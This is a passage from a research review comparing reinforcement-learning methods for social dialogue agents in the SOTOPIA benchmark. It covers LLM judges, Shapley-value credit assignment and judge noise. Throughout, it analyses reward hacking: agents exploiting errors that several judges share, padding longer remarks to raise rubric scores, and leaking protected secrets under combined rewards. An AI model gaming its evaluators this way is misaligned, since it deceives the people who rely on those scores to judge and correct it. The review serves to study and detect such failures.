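| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the five models' agreement that there was no reward hacking. The agreement makes a quirk of GPT-4o an unlikely explanation, but the models may share a weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement among judges can reveal their individual errors but not an error they all share.

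Agents can exploit such errors in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school mathematics problems with several evaluators instead of one. The reward became smoother, but the model's real accuracy still fell after an initial improvement, while the evaluators' scores kept rising.

For the human study, Yu and colleagues took two conversations per method from each of the 14 hard scenarios, or 28 per method. The imitation model usually played the other character. Four raters from the research group or its circle first scored five sample conversations, discussed their differences and agreed on common scores. Two of them then rated each study conversation without knowing which method had produced it. They read the transcript and both characters' goals and scored each character's success from 0 to 10.

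Human raters confirmed the improvement from the goal reward but hardly any from the extra dimensions. From SOTOPIA-π to the goal-only agent, the score rose by 0.37 according to GPT-4o and 0.39 according to human raters. From the goal-only agent to the agent with three rewards, it rose by 0.60 according to GPT-4o but only 0.09 according to human raters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by how the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge changes during training, because a judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't make the gap grow. By this measure, with human raters as the stronger judge, the goal reward left the gap at 1.4 points and the extra dimensions widened it to 1.9, whereas one would expect it to narrow if they reduced exploitation of the judge.

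The sample is too small to be sure. If goal scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of about 2.5, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations each has a standard error of about 0.7. The human result is then compatible both with no gain from the extra dimensions and with a gain of 0.60 or more. GPT-4o's figures here are also identical to its averages over the full test of 140 conversations, so the human and GPT-4o scores may not cover the same conversations. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.75 for the goal-only agent and 0.87 for the agent trained with three rewards. GPT-4o therefore apparently distinguished the goal-only agent's better conversations from its worse ones quite well, even if it overrated them on the whole.

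### Longer remarks and a weaker reward model

If the five judges share a weakness, it may well be a bias toward length. The imitation model averaged 37 words per utterance, the goal-only agent 52 and the agent with three rewards 77. People in the original SOTOPIA study used about 17 words per turn. Conversations also grew from 14.4 turns to 19.6, close to SOTOPIA's limit of 20, so most probably ended only because they reached it.

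Yu and colleagues present the longer remarks as a sign of richer conversation, since training often makes agents collapse into short, formulaic replies. One of their examples is again about a cold night and a single blanket. In one remark, the trained agent, playing Naomi, sympathises with Sophia, offers to stay close to the fire and suggests sharing the blanket. These help the relationship, knowledge and goal scores respectively. This may well be good persuasion, but averaging three rewards also encourages the agent to address every dimension in every remark.

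Research has found that lengthening an answer can raise its score on a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria, while making the answer worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on summed rubric scores for medical consultations wrote four times as much as before. One answer advised seeking emergency care only after two thousand characters. Two judges who read the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. For dialogue and writing tasks, however, both judges preferred the trained model, so the medical result can't be assumed to hold for SOTOPIA.

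*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar split in strong judges' preferences on medical questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. More accurate scoring didn't solve the problem, because the rubric left out qualities such as conciseness and relevance. SOTOPIA doesn't score conciseness either.

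The candidate-picking test by Yu and colleagues raises doubts about the combined reward model. On the hard scenarios, picking remarks with this model gave a goal score of 6.85, barely above the 6.76 for imitation without picking. A reward model trained on the goal alone reached 6.97 with direct labels and 7.20 with scaled ones. The combined model's average over all seven dimensions was no better, at 3.25 against 3.27 and 3.35 for the goal-only versions. If the extra dimensions had made the reward model better at recognising good remarks, it should have outscored the goal-only versions in this test.

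A reward model that is poor at picking good answers can still be useful for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy alone didn't predict how much the trained model improved in reinforcement learning. How widely the reward model's scores varied across the trained model's own answers predicted improvement much better. The combined labels could therefore have helped training in ways that picking answers doesn't measure.

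The results also fit a less favourable explanation, in which the reward model is biased towards longer remarks. When the reward model only selects among candidates, it is limited to remarks the imitation model would write anyway, most of them fairly short. During training, the agent can shift towards much longer remarks, so such a bias would have far more effect. Repeating the main test with a word limit on each remark would help to decide between the explanations.

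### The secrets that no reward protected

Using several reward dimensions should help most against neglect of qualities other than the goal, and it did for the qualities the rewards covered. Training on the goal alone left the relationship score on the hard scenarios at 2.49, the same as after imitation learning, while training on all three rewards raised it to 3.41. The score for financial and material benefits also rose from 0.56 to 1.16, although no reward covered it.

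The characters got worse at keeping secrets. The table shows the average secret-keeping score over all 90 scenarios, where 0 means the character gave nothing away and −10 means it leaked a critical secret.

| Reward | Secrets |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | −0.09 |
| Goal | −0.06 |
| Relationship | −0.03 |
| Knowledge | −0.03 |
| All three, equal weights | −0.61 |
| All three, relationship doubled | −0.74 |
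| All three, knowledge doubled | −1.18 |
| All three, goal doubled | −1.31 |

Over 180 conversations, an average secret score of −0.61 is equivalent to 11 complete leaks, compared with fewer than two for the imitation model. With the goal weight doubled, the score is equivalent to about 24. More conversations than this may contain a leak, since partial leaks lower the score less. The original GPT-4 judge was also too lenient about secrets, and GPT-4o may be as well. But the drop in the secret score lowers the average of all seven dimensions by only 0.07, and that average still rose from 3.55 to 3.94.

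Every weighting of the three rewards had this effect, but no single reward did, so it is unlikely to be a chance result from one training run. Training on the relationship or knowledge reward alone didn't produce more leaks, which counts against the explanation that both rewards encourage sharing personal things because it can build trust and give the partner new information. Longer remarks may contribute to the leaks by giving the agent more opportunities to reveal something. Adding believability as a fourth reward brought the secrets score back to −0.08 but made the goal score much lower.

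Yu and colleagues also ran two general safety tests. In the first, the models continued passages likely to elicit toxic language. Under ordinary instructions, the probability of a toxic continuation was 0.78 for the imitation model and 0.50 for the agent trained with three rewards. In the second, the models answered common-sense moral questions, and both got 86 percent right. When the instructions were meant to provoke bad behaviour, the two models scored nearly the same. These tests show that training didn't make the agent generally toxic or poor at moral judgement, but they don't measure whether it reveals secrets, misleads a partner or applies unfair pressure in a conversation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception.

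Researchers could add a secrecy score to the average, but a large enough gain on another dimension would still outweigh a leak. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. In their mathematics experiments, a model earned the reward for brevity only when its answer was correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, although more answers ran over the length limit. For a social agent, researchers could give the goal reward only in conversations where the agent kept its secret. Ana's model would then get no goal reward for winning the swap by revealing something she wanted kept private.

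## SAVOIR: dividing credit by Shapley values

Sotopia-RL uses GPT-4o to judge which remarks mattered. In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues raise two objections to this. GPT-4o bases its judgment only on the outcome that occurred, so it may undervalue a remark that made other good outcomes possible. It also isn't guaranteed to divide the credit fairly.

SAVOIR addresses the first objection by simulating how the conversation might continue, and the second by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rest of the training follows Sotopia-RL, with the same base model.

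### What a set of remarks is worth

Feng and colleagues treat the agent's remarks in a finished conversation as the members of a team. For any set $S$ of these remarks, they construct a shortened history that contains only those remarks and the partner's replies to them. An agent model and a partner model continue from there to the end, and SOTOPIA's scoring system gives each completed conversation $\tau_j$ a score $U$. The value of the set is the average over $J$ continuations:

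$$v(S) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} U(\tau_j)$$

SAVOIR uses two continuations per set. The score is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for the relationship and 0.2 for knowledge.

In Ana's conversation about the cleaning shift, one set might contain only the exam question and the swap. The simulated Ana and her flatmate would then start from those two remarks and his two answers. With the empty set, $\varnothing$, they would start from scratch. The full set, $N$, leaves little to simulate, so its value is roughly the score of the actual conversation. The difference $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ therefore measures how much better this conversation went than an average new attempt.

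### Averaging over every order

A remark can add more to one set than to another. The Shapley value deals with this by letting the members join the team one at a time, recording how much each adds on joining, and averaging over all possible orders. For remark $i$ out of $n$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. Feng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the second of three remarks:

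| Order of joining | Remarks already there | Value added by remark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | none | 1.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | none | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.6 |

The average is 5.4/6 = 0.9. The remark adds 1.2 on its own but only half as much when the other two are present, perhaps because they have some of the same effect.

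The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two remarks that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- Null player: a remark that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, each credit is the sum of the two corresponding credits.

SAVOIR's claim to be fair depends on these properties. But giving up even one of them, such as symmetry or additivity, makes other divisions possible, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The argument for the Shapley value is therefore only as good as the argument for each property in the case at hand.

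### From 256 sets to 98

Eight remarks form 256 different sets, and ten form 1,024. To avoid simulating continuations for all of them, SAVOIR uses KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that the Shapley values are also the solution to a regression. It predicts the value of each set as a constant plus the credits of the remarks in the set, and it minimises the squared errors with these weights:

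$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the regression must match their values exactly. This makes the constant equal to $v(\varnothing)$ and the sum of the credits equal to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. SAVOIR estimates the credits from a sample of up to $12n+2$ sets, with a maximum of 200. The sample includes the empty set, the full set, every set with just one remark and every set that lacks just one. Most of the other sampled sets are also very small or very large.

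In the paper's longer example, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game, but Benjamin needs help with a speech. Mia says what she wants, offers to help him in return, refines the offer (five more minutes, then a detailed outline) and closes the deal. A conversation from scratch is worth 5.0, and this one is worth 8.0. Her four remarks get credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the difference of 3.0, as Shapley values must.

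Some of the paper's other arithmetic is wrong:

- The regression formula lacks the constant, and without it no credits could reproduce the empty set's value of 5.0. The credits in the example add up correctly, so this looks like an omission on paper only.
- For a set with one of four remarks, the weight formula gives 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, but the table in the example has 0.33. This is harmless if all the weights are too large by the same factor, because only their ratios matter.
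- To estimate the cost, Feng and colleagues assume 16 remarks by the agent and arrive at 98 sets. Their formula gives 194 sets for 16 remarks and 98 for eight. Eight is also more realistic, since SOTOPIA conversations end after 20 turns by both speakers.

With two continuations each, 98 sets require 196 simulations per conversation, or about 1.5 million for 7,500 conversations. Feng and colleagues say this took 20 hours on two Nvidia A100 chips, which works out to about 20 simulations a second. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such chip can generate up to 5,000 tokens a second with a model of this size. At that speed, continuations could average at most about 490 tokens, and no time would remain to train the reward model, which Feng and colleagues' cost breakdown includes in the same 20 hours. Their paper also describes the 7,500 as individual utterances.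 These would come from only about 940 conversations, which would make the 20 hours much more plausible.

The credits are also noisy. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that random variation caused almost all of KernelSHAP's error, and showed how to measure and reduce it. SAVOIR's two continuations per set add further noise. Suppose the scores of continuations from the same point have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the calculation covers all 16 sets of Mia's remarks, the difference between two of her credits has a standard error of about 0.5. The credits for her three weaker remarks differ by no more than that, so their ranking could be due to chance.

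Covert and Lee describe the usual procedure as drawing sets in proportion to their weights and then counting each draw equally. SAVOIR also draws very small and very large sets more often, but it then gives them more weight again in the regression. Unless it counts repeated draws only once, its results may not approach the true Shapley values, even with a large sample.

### Conversations with remarks missing

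The Shapley formula takes the value of each set as given. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that credits are meaningful only relative to choices such as how to value a set, which is often the most important choice. For SAVOIR, valuing a set means deciding what a conversation would be like without one of its remarks.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies Shapley values to systems of several language models, which can still run with one model removed. Removing a remark from a conversation is harder because later remarks refer back to it. Mia's second remark begins "In return, I promise to help you". When SAVOIR evaluates that remark alone, she opens the conversation by offering something in return for a favour she hasn't asked for. Without her third remark, she says "Great, let's get started then" before anyone has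 agreed on terms. The resulting scores partly reflect how well the models handle an incoherent history.

The partner's replies can also misdirect credit. Suppose SAVOIR removes Ana's swap but keeps her thanks and the flatmate's answer, "No problem, I'll do Saturday." The simulated flatmate will probably treat the matter as settled, and the judge may too. The thanks then get credit for an agreement that the swap produced.

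Keeping these replies also makes SAVOIR only partly forward-looking. The reply to each remark in a set is always the one the partner actually gave, and only the rest of the conversation varies, although Feng and colleagues write that SAVOIR considers "all possible partner responses". If the flatmate accepted the swap because he happened to be relaxed that day, his acceptance raises the value of every set that contains the swap.

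Shapley values have the same difficulty in their most common use in machine learning, which is explaining a model's prediction by dividing credit among the features of its input. To value a set of features, researchers must fill in the missing ones, often with values from other examples. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this goes wrong. They generated data in which outliers differed from normal cases in the first five of 20 features, and trained a detector that classified every case correctly. The right explanation of an outlier gives those five features the most credit. When missing values were filled in from other cases, a quarter of the explanations were wrong in data with little noise, and two thirds in data with the most. The main cause was that combining values from different cases created new outliers. Filling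 the gaps with realistic values produced far fewer errors.

Removing parts of a text has a similar effect. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), if a language model wasn't trained on masked text, its response to such text may depend on its prior tendencies, and the explanation then reflects those tendencies too.

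Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two ways of filling gaps a catch-22. Unrealistic values test a model on inputs it will never receive, while realistic ones require another model of how the features depend on each other. To keep the dialogue realistic, SAVOIR would have to rewrite the later remarks to fit the shortened history, but then they would no longer be the remarks Ana made.

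The error rates for outlier detection don't carry over to dialogue, and language models may handle gaps in a conversation fairly well. Replays like those suggested for Sotopia-RL's labels could test whether they do. Since SOTOPIA lets a character do nothing, researchers could replace a remark with silence and compare the drop in score with the credit SAVOIR gave that remark.

### Every conversation has a 10 and a 0

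Before training the reward model, SAVOIR rescales the credits within each conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10. Mia's credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. They add up to 15 instead of 3, so the efficiency property no longer holds. Her closing remark also gets 0, although it helped a little.

The effect is worse when a conversation fails. Suppose Ana's four remarks have credits of −0.1, −0.2, −2.5 and −0.4. Rescaling changes these to 10, 9.6, 0 and 8.8. The reward model then learns to give Ana's first remark, which was slightly harmful, the highest possible score and Mia's slightly helpful one the lowest.

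Symmetry is the only one of the four properties that reliably still holds. A remark that adds nothing gets 0 only if no other remark did harm, and credits for separate scores no longer add up because each set of credits needs its own scaling. The labels also lose information about how well the conversation went overall, which Sotopia-RL keeps by multiplying each rating by the episode's score.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. It multiplies the differences between Mia's credits by about 8, so a standard error of 0.4 in one credit becomes more than 3 points on the new scale. If all the remarks in a conversation contributed equally, the differences between their estimated credits are pure noise, and rescaling stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 10. The reward model can average out some of this noise over many conversations. Dividing the credits in all conversations by the same number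 would avoid the problem and preserve their signs and relative sizes.

### A fair share can favour the wrong remark

Even exact Shapley values may be the wrong reward for an agent that has to choose its next remark. Suppose the flatmate has just told Ana about his exam, and her expected score is 5. If she asks which days he is free, she will nearly always follow up with a suitable swap, so her expected score rises to 9. If she proposes a swap immediately, it rises only to 8, so she should ask the question.

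Suppose she asks it and then proposes the swap. To keep the calculation simple, the team consists of only these two remarks. The empty set is worth 5, the question alone 9, the swap alone 8 and both together 9. The question adds 4 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. In a conversation where she proposes the swap immediately, the swap gets the whole gain of 3.

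| Measure | Question about free days | Immediate swap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score after the remark | 9 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 3 |
| Rise in expected score | 4 | 3 |

The question correctly ranks higher in the simulations, but the Shapley value reverses the ranking because the credit is split between the question and the swap that follows. Sotopia-RL's labels contain the same error. Rescaling changes the numbers again, depending on the other remarks in each conversation.

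An utterance's Shapley value can also change because of what the speaker says later. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes the other features' credit. If Ana later repeats her question to no effect, the original question's credit falls from 2.5 to 1.5, even though asking it was just as good a choice at the time.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) offers a solution for data with a natural order, which is to average only over orders that respect it. This gives up symmetry but keeps the other three properties. A conversation has only one such order, so each remark's credit is the rise in expected score when the speaker makes it, as in the last row of the table. The credits still add up to the total. For eight remarks, this takes nine values instead of 98, and every simulation starts from a real opening of the conversation.

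Frye and colleagues tested the idea on a model that classified recordings of brain activity, each 178 time steps long, as showing a seizure or not. Ordinary Shapley values gave substantial credit to steps throughout the recording. When the calculation respected the order of the steps, credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25, because the later ones added little new information.

Kazemnejad and colleagues apply the same principle to mathematics with VinePPO. Like Math-Shepherd, it has the model finish partial solutions several times, but it credits each step with the resulting change in the success rate. In their experiments, VinePPO outperformed both PPO and GRPO and matched their best results in as little as a third of the time. They also found that PPO's learned value function ranked alternative steps little better than chance, which suggests that simulation can be worth the extra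 computation.

The same method should work in SOTOPIA. Zhang proves that comparing two actions gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them if both start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules. Restarting a conversation just before a remark, with the partner's private goal unchanged, comes close to meeting these conditions, but deleting the remark and keeping what followed does not.

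### What the two parts contributed

Feng and colleagues tested the two parts of SAVOIR separately on the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as partner and judge.

| Method | Goal | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-RL, rerun | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Simulations only | 6.89 | 3.38 |
| Shapley values only | 6.96 | 3.42 |
| SAVOIR | 7.18 | 3.51 |

The paper describes the difference of 0.50 as a 7.5 percent gain over the strongest baseline, but two of its other baselines scored higher than the rerun. GPT-4o scored 6.97, and DSI, a method that trains models to use conversational strategies, scored 6.87. SAVOIR leads them by 0.21 and 0.31. The rerun also scored below the 7.17 that Yu and colleagues reported.

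In the simulations-only version, a remark's reward is the value of the set containing only that remark. The Shapley-only version is hard to make sense of. According to the paper, it replaces each set's simulated value with the final score of the actual conversation. Every set then has the same value, so no remark adds anything and all the Shapley values are 0. If the empty set counts as 0 instead, all the remarks get equal credit. The credits are identical in both cases, so rescaling can't turn them into a ranking.

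In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with equal credit scored more than a point lower than one trained by imitation alone. In SAVOIR's comparison, equal credit apparently beat both Sotopia-RL and the simulations. Either the experiment did not follow its published description, or these differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points come from something other than how credit was divided. The comparison therefore can't show that Shapley values helped.

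Another experiment varied the weights of the three reward dimensions.

| Weights for goal, relationship and knowledge | Goal | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (standard) | 7.18 | 3.51 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 7.12 | 3.38 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.05 | 3.49 |
| equal | 6.98 | 3.46 |

The range of 0.20 across the choices of weights is about as large as the gain from adding either part of SAVOIR, though Feng and colleagues conclude that the choice matters little. The weights also complicate the comparison with Sotopia-RL, whose standard version weights the three dimensions equally. With equal weights, SAVOIR's lead over the rerun shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30.

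SAVOIR also needs a lot of labelled data. With 2,000 labelled conversations, the agent's goal score was 6.23, well below that of the Sotopia-RL rerun. It rose to 7.18 with 7,500, and the largest improvement came between 3,000 and 5,000. Training Sotopia-RL on the same numbers of conversations would show whether SAVOIR uses its data better, and whether its extra simulations help more than using the same resources to label more conversations without them.

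Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did poorly in the same test. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning. But these models were not trained in SOTOPIA, whereas the SAVOIR agent was. Yu and colleagues cite a score of 7.50 on hard scenarios for AMPO, a method that trains social agents to reason before they speak.

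### What five annotators preferred

Five expert annotators compared SAVOIR with Sotopia-RL on the 14 hard scenarios. They rated how strategic the agents' responses were on a scale from 1 to 5, and SAVOIR averaged 4.06 while Sotopia-RL averaged 3.41. They also compared the scores that the two reward models gave to individual utterances. They considered SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67.1 percent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7 percent. They judged SAVOIR better at recognising remarks that set up later success in 62.9 percent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL better in 15.7 percent.

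These percentages come from 70 judgements per question, five for each scenario, so the judgements are not independent. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, at 0.52, but their preference for SAVOIR is still too large to dismiss.

It is less clear what this means for the agent's social skill. The instructions reserved the top rating for responses that combined several tactics, such as framing and anchoring (starting with a figure that influences the rest of the negotiation). An agent can use these tactics and still fail to achieve its goal. The study didn't measure whether the agents achieved their goals, so the higher goal scores are based only on GPT-4o's judgement.

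In the comparisons of reward models, the annotators' approval shows that SAVOIR's scores look sensible, but not that the highly scored remarks improved the outcome. The human check of Sotopia-RL's labels has the same limit.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference. Sophia has back pain and wants to sleep in a separate bed without hurting her partner Eli's feelings. When he suggests a mattress topper and extra pillows, she thanks him but asks for separate beds. SAVOIR's reward model gives her request a neutral score, which Feng and colleagues consider right because Eli might feel rejected. They add that other models overrate such remarks for their politeness. Their reading is reasonable, but simulating Eli's reactions to this request and a gentler one would provide better evidence.

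### A smaller lead with stronger partners

*SAVOIR* reports a goal score of 6.64 on the hard scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partner, against 6.54 for Sotopia-RL. This lead of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.50 lead with GPT-4o as partner, and smaller than the effect of changing the reward weights.

SAVOIR's score was 10.7 percent lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its partner than with Claude, and 17.8 percent lower with Gemini 3 Pro, which works out to about 5.9 and 5.5. Feng and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of partners, which would help if the agent has learned habits that work mainly on weaker models. But many of the hard scenarios involve conflicting goals, and a partner that bargains better will leave any opponent with less. Testing Sotopia-RL and an untrained model with the same two partners would show how much of the decline is specific to SAVOIR.

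## LHRL-VGR: a reward that switches between goal progress and strategy

SAVOIR simulates almost 200 continuations to divide the credit for one conversation, but LHRL-VGR, from August 2026, doesn't simulate any. Instead, a judge scores how close the agent is to its goal before and after a reply, and the change determines the reward. If the judge gives the agent's possible replies nearly the same score, the reward depends on how well each reply carries out a strategy that the agent wrote beforehand.

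LHRL-VGR stands for "linearized hierarchical reinforcement learning with variance-gated rewards". *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* gives two reasons for the method. Agents may be learning shortcuts, which are utterances that raise the score without requiring social skill. Rewarding every turn for progress towards the goal may also be a mistake, since an apology serves a different purpose from an offer.

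### A strategy before every remark

The agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model, uses a format called Think-Strategy-Response. It reasons about the conversation, then writes a strategy of 20 to 50 words with an objective for the current turn. In a second step, the same model writes the utterance, given the strategy and the conversation so far but not its earlier reasoning.

In one example, Finnegan wants to support his colleague Sophia at work without getting involved with her outside it. His objective for the turn is to reassure her "without overcommitting", so he offers to send a meeting reminder and agrees to check in with her mid-week. A judge looking only for progress toward his goal might find little in this remark, even though it carries out the strategy.

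The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations in this format, then trains with GRPO on single turns. As in Sotopia-RL, no partner replies to the new remarks. *EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained the strategies themselves, using GPT-4o to pick out the critical ones after each conversation ended.

### Progress relative to the room left

During training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges goal completion on a scale from 0 to 10. Its instructions include both characters' goals, so it can take into account what the partner is hiding, which the labelling model in Sotopia-RL could not.

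If the score is $s$ before the remark and changes by $g$, the goal reward is:

$$r^{goal} = \frac{\hat g + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat g = \begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g \ge 0\\ g/s & \text{if } g < 0\end{cases}$$

A remark that raises the score from 6 to 8 gains half of the four points still available, so $\hat g$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. A remark that lowers it from 6 to 3 loses half of the agent's six points, so the reward is 0.25. If the score doesn't change, the reward is 0.5.

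*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in its method, AMPO. The rule has less effect than it seems to, because GRPO compares replies to the same conversation, which all start from the same score. Replies that raise the score from 6 to 7, 8 and 9 get the same advantages as they would from the raw scores. The scaling matters mainly when some replies raise the score and others lower it. If the score starts at 2, losing a point lowers the reward by 0.25, but gaining one raises it by only 0.06.

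Even so, replacing the scaled change with the absolute score lowered AMPO's goal score on the hard scenarios from 7.85 to 7.21 in self-play. The starting score alone is unlikely to explain this drop. The absolute score may have combined badly with AMPO's other rewards, such as a fixed penalty of −2 for answers in the wrong format.

LHRL-VGR discourages repetition by multiplying the reward by a second factor, which is 1 minus the overlap in pairs of adjacent words between the agent's remark and its previous one. Suppose Ana says "could you take my Saturday shift" and then "could you take it". The remarks contain five and three word pairs and share two, so the overlap is 2 × 2/(5 + 3) = 0.5. The factor is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which reduces a goal reward of 0.75 to 0.375.

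### When the scores hardly differ

For each training turn, the agent writes eight replies based on the same strategy. If the variance of their goal scores is above a threshold $\theta$, the goal reward applies. Otherwise, the judge compares the eight replies and rates from 0 to 5 how well each follows the strategy:

$$r = \begin{cases} r^{goal} \cdot r^{rep} & \text{if the variance is above } \theta\\ r^{follow} \cdot r^{rep} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

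The best threshold in the experiments was 0.3. The judge gives whole-number scores, and eight such scores that differ by at most one point have a variance below 0.3. The goal reward can therefore apply only if two replies score at least two points apart.

The reward switches because judges are inconsistent. The researchers had the judge score 50 SOTOPIA dialogues, each in eight versions that differed only trivially, for example by an extra space or one substituted word. They also had it score eight different replies to the same dialogue.

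| Variance of the eight scores | Trivial changes | Different replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 44.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Above 0.6 | 0% | 34.6% |

The sample sizes are unclear. With 50 dialogues, every percentage would be a multiple of 2, but the percentages in the first column fit a sample of nine dialogues, or a multiple of nine, and those in the second fit a sample of 81.

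Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found that language models often gave different ratings when they repeated a task with the same prompt. Forcing a model to give the same rating every time made its ratings match people's ratings less closely. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one rating in five differed from the judge model's most frequent rating of the same answer.

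Such noise is especially harmful in GRPO, which magnifies small differences between scores. It can also reverse the sign of an advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this problem. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the true differences, training will discourage a reply one standard deviation better than average about 15 percent of the time.

But a threshold of 0.3 is too low to filter out this noise. At least a third of the trivially altered groups had a variance above 0.4, so the switch would have treated their differences as real. A threshold of 0.6 would have excluded all of them and kept about a third of the groups with different replies. Yet the agent's goal score fell steadily as the threshold rose above 0.3. The goal reward therefore seems useful even when noisy, which weakens the case for replacing it.

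The ratings for following the strategy also come from a language model, and the researchers did not measure the noise in these ratings. Scoring each reply several times and averaging the results would reduce random errors but not a judge's consistent biases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated judgments by the same judge agreed 86 percent of the time, but judgments by different judges agreed only 76 percent of the time. A remedy that needs less compute is to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which improved results with noisy rewards in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025).

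### From the remark back to the strategy

The strategies have their own rewards. The agent writes eight strategies for each turn, and the judge predicts how the conversation would go under each. It rates the predicted outcome from 0 to 5, mainly on how well it serves the goal, and subtracts points for likely harm such as a leaked secret or a damaged relationship. A strategy can earn up to 2 more points for containing both clear guidance and an objective.

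The agent then writes one utterance for each strategy, and the strategy receives that utterance's goal reward, whatever the switch would have decided. GRPO calculates separate advantages for the strategy's own score ($A^s$) and for the reward passed back from the utterance ($A^{tg}$), then combines them:

$$A = \alpha A^s + (1-\alpha) A^{tg}$$

The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.4, which gives the utterance's immediate result more weight than the prediction. The eight replies in the second step are based on the strategy with the highest individual score.

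### What the strategies and the switch added

The researchers tested the agent with GPT-4o as partner and judge, and averaged the scores over four runs. The runs appear to be repeated evaluations, so they wouldn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

| Training | Goal, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Average of all seven, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.74 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
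| Imitation only | 8.27 | 7.11 | 3.52 |
| Goal reward for both steps | 8.56 | 7.23 | 3.50 |
| Utterances only | 8.48 | 7.20 | 3.54 |
| Strategies only | 8.63 | 7.45 | 3.56 |
| LHRL-VGR | 8.78 | 7.65 | 3.71 |

On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o scored 6.97, Sotopia-RL 7.17 and AMPO 7.50. LHRL-VGR's lead over AMPO is small, and AMPO used a different judge in training, Qwen2.5-72B.

More than two thirds of the improvement on the hard scenarios came from imitating GPT-4o. Of the rest, training the strategies contributed more than training the utterances. The researchers suggest that a fixed strategy leaves little room to improve the wording.

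They also removed one reward at a time and tested the agent on the hard scenarios again:

| Reward removed | Goal | Relationship | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 3.40 | 3.69 |
| Goal progress | 7.21 | 3.39 | 3.30 |
| Following the strategy | 7.50 | 3.32 | 3.51 |
| Non-repetition | 7.59 | 3.37 | 3.53 |
| Predicted outcome | 7.20 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Complete strategy | 7.41 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
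| Goal reward passed back | 7.25 | 3.10 | 3.51 |

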